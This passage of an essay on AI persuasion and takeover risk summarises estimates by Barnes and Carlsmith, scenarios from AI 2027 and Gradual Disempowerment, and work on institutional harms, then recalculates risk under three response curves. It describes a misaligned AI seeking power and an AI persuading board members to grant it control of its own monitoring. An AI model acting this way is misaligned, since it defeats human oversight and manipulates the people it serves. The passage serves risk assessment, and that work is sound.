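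Barnes estimated a 15% probability that the persuader would become possible at least a year before AI could plan strategically over long periods, and 30% each for the companion and the assistant. Barnes called these "very made-up numbers". The essay also gives reasons for doubt. Evolution should have made people hard to manipulate, and only about 5% of Americans changed their party leaning between 2011 and 2017.

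In Barnes's account, persuasion causes harm by changing mass opinion. People would use AI to spread their ideologies and to shield their children from rival ones, so the most aggressively spread ideologies would become dominant. Society might then split into isolated groups or settle into permanent authoritarianism, and would handle dangerous technologies badly. Barnes also suggests that a persuader could keep its influence even if its effect on people fades, as long as they trust it enough to come back before the effect wears off.

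Barnes judged the threat from persuasion as a separate problem to be "maybe 10x smaller" than that of ordinary alignment failure, in which a misaligned AI seeks power. Barnes also estimated that persuasion on a societal scale would play a significant part in about a quarter of alignment-failure scenarios. That quarter includes takeovers that might have succeeded without persuasion, so preventing persuasion would not necessarily remove a quarter of the risk.

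Neither figure is a probability until someone supplies the risk of alignment failure. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith did so in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report he completed in 2021. He multiplied six probabilities, each of which assumes that the earlier steps have happened:

| Step | Probability |
|---|---:|
| Advanced AI that can plan and act becomes feasible by 2070 | 65% |
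| People have strong incentives to build it | 80% |
| Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive | 40% |
| Some misaligned systems seek power in ways that do great damage | 65% |
| This grows into the permanent disempowerment of humanity | 40% |
| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Carlsmith multiplied the probabilities of the steps in his argument to get about 5%, and later raised his estimate to more than 10%. He gave no separate probability for persuasion. He treated it as one of several ways AI systems might gain power, so its contribution is included in the probabilities for the steps on damage and disempowerment.

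### Persuading a few people

In *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025, public opinion matters little. In the ending where AI takes over, the systems win the trust of a company's leaders and the government, who give them more and more responsibility. In the essay on persuasive misaligned AI discussed earlier, the AI also persuades someone in power, turning a politician against an adviser.

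Mass tipping points hardly affect the probability of a takeover that needs only a few people. The institution's rules set any threshold, and an assessor can read them. Suppose a board of nine needs five votes to give an AI system control of its own monitoring, and four members already agree. The larger uncertainty is whether the AI could persuade a fifth member, and experiments on strangers discussing public policy provide little evidence about that.

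Mass opinion could still matter indirectly, by determining who sits on the board or whether the law requires one. A risk assessment should estimate this route separately. With a single figure for "persuasion", a finding that chatbots rarely change votes would wrongly lower the estimated risk of their persuading board members.

### Harms that reinforce one another

Persuasion can also raise the risk of a takeover without winning the AI any supporters. In his 2020 essay *Persuasion Tools*, Kokotajlo argued that better tools for persuasion could damage a society's ability to reason together before any AI was capable of seizing power on its own. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, describes a slower process in which AI replaces human workers, creators and officials, and institutions have less and less reason to serve people. Influence over culture is part of that process.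 Neither work estimates how much of the risk comes from persuasion.

*AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems*, a March 2026 working draft by Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues, identifies seven ways in which AI could weaken institutions. It shares much of its text and many of its authors with an earlier preprint, *Safe Models Do Not Guarantee Safe Societies* (Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026), so the two count as one argument. Their central claim is that AI outputs that are harmless individually can cause harm together. For example, a single AI-written comment on a proposed regulation does no damage, but a million could overwhelm the agency that has to read them.

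The response curve in this case is flat at first and then steep. Suppose an agency can read 10,000 comments a month and receives 9,000 genuine ones. It can also read the first 1,000 AI-written comments, but each one after that adds to a backlog. Something similar happened without AI after the 2020 election, when activists sent so many requests for public records that Maricopa County in Arizona had to divert staff from running elections.

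Two of the seven mechanisms have opposing effects. If many people rely on similar models, their opinions may converge, and they will make the same mistakes. If each model adapts to its user, people's existing views may harden instead. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues accept that it is hard to predict which effect will be stronger. Which one is stronger would change a risk estimate considerably, because convergence pushes many decisions the same way, while hardened views make people more difficult to persuade.

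They also warn that a society with weakened institutions would be less able to coordinate against catastrophic risks. The effects of separate harms might therefore multiply. Suppose, with invented numbers, that persuasion makes a takeover attempt 50% more likely, and that weakened institutions make each attempt 50% more likely to succeed. The risk of a successful takeover would then be 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25 times as high, a rise of 125%, whereas adding the two increases would give only 100%.

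Michael Lawrence, Thomas Homer-Dixon and colleagues (2024) offer a more general model in their research on "polycrises". They distinguish slow stresses, which make a system fragile, from the sudden events that push it into crisis, and describe how a crisis in one system can set off another. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh applies similar reasoning to AI, arguing that moderate harms such as manipulation and loss of trust could accumulate until an ordinary shock causes a collapse. In the previous section's terms, the slow harms bring the system closer to its tipping point.

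If the harms reinforce one another, an assessment that examines each separately will underestimate the total risk. But that reinforcement needs evidence, and some harms may weaken others. For example, people who stop trusting what they read online may become harder for an AI to manipulate. None of these works measures how strongly the harms interact, so they give a reason to test for a steepening curve but no estimate of how steep it would be.

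### One estimate under three curves

None of these assessments provides both a probability and a response curve, so the following recalculation is hypothetical. It treats Carlsmith's original 5% as the risk from alignment failure and uses Barnes's figure of one-tenth for the relative size of the persuasion risk, which gives a persuasion risk of 0.5%. Neither author combined the figures this way.

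Barnes's other probabilities can be turned into three cases. Suppose that highly competent persuasion is possible with a probability of 15%, that only moderate persuasion (the companion or the assistant) is possible with a further 15%, and that neither is possible with the remaining 70%. Suppose also that highly competent systems persuade four times as many people as moderate ones, and that persuasion adds no risk in the third case. If the response curve is straight, an overall risk of 0.5% implies a risk of 0.67% with moderate persuasion and 2.67% with highly competent persuasion, since

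0.15 × 0.67% + 0.15 × 2.67% = 0.5%

If the 0.67% stays fixed but the curve changes, quadrupling the number of persuaded people multiplies the risk by 16 on the steepening curve and by two on the flattening curve.

| Response curve | Risk with moderate persuasion | Risk with highly competent persuasion | Overall risk |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Straight | 0.67% | 2.7% | 0.5% |
| Steepening | 0.67% | 10.7% | 1.7% |
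| Flattening | 0.67% | 1.3% | 0.3% |

The overall risk more than triples if the curve steepens and falls by two-fifths if it flattens. The range widens the further the estimate is extrapolated from its starting case. If highly competent systems persuaded ten times as many people, rather than four times as many, the same calculation would give 4.6% for the steepening curve and 0.19% for the flattening one.

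The result also depends on which case the assessor already knows about. Suppose the 2.67% for highly competent persuasion is reliable, and the assessor has to infer the risk posed by moderate persuasion. The steepening curve then gives an overall risk of 0.43%, and the flattening curve gives 0.6%. The flattening curve now gives the higher risk. Both answers are close to the original 0.5% because most of the risk comes from the case already known.

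For comparison, using Carlsmith's later estimate would at least double every figure. The shape of the curve therefore matters about as much as the disagreement over alignment failure, if the evidence comes from weaker systems than the ones that would cause most of the harm. Today's chatbots may be such weaker systems, since none of the experiments has shown an AI that half of forewarned people would trust above every other source.
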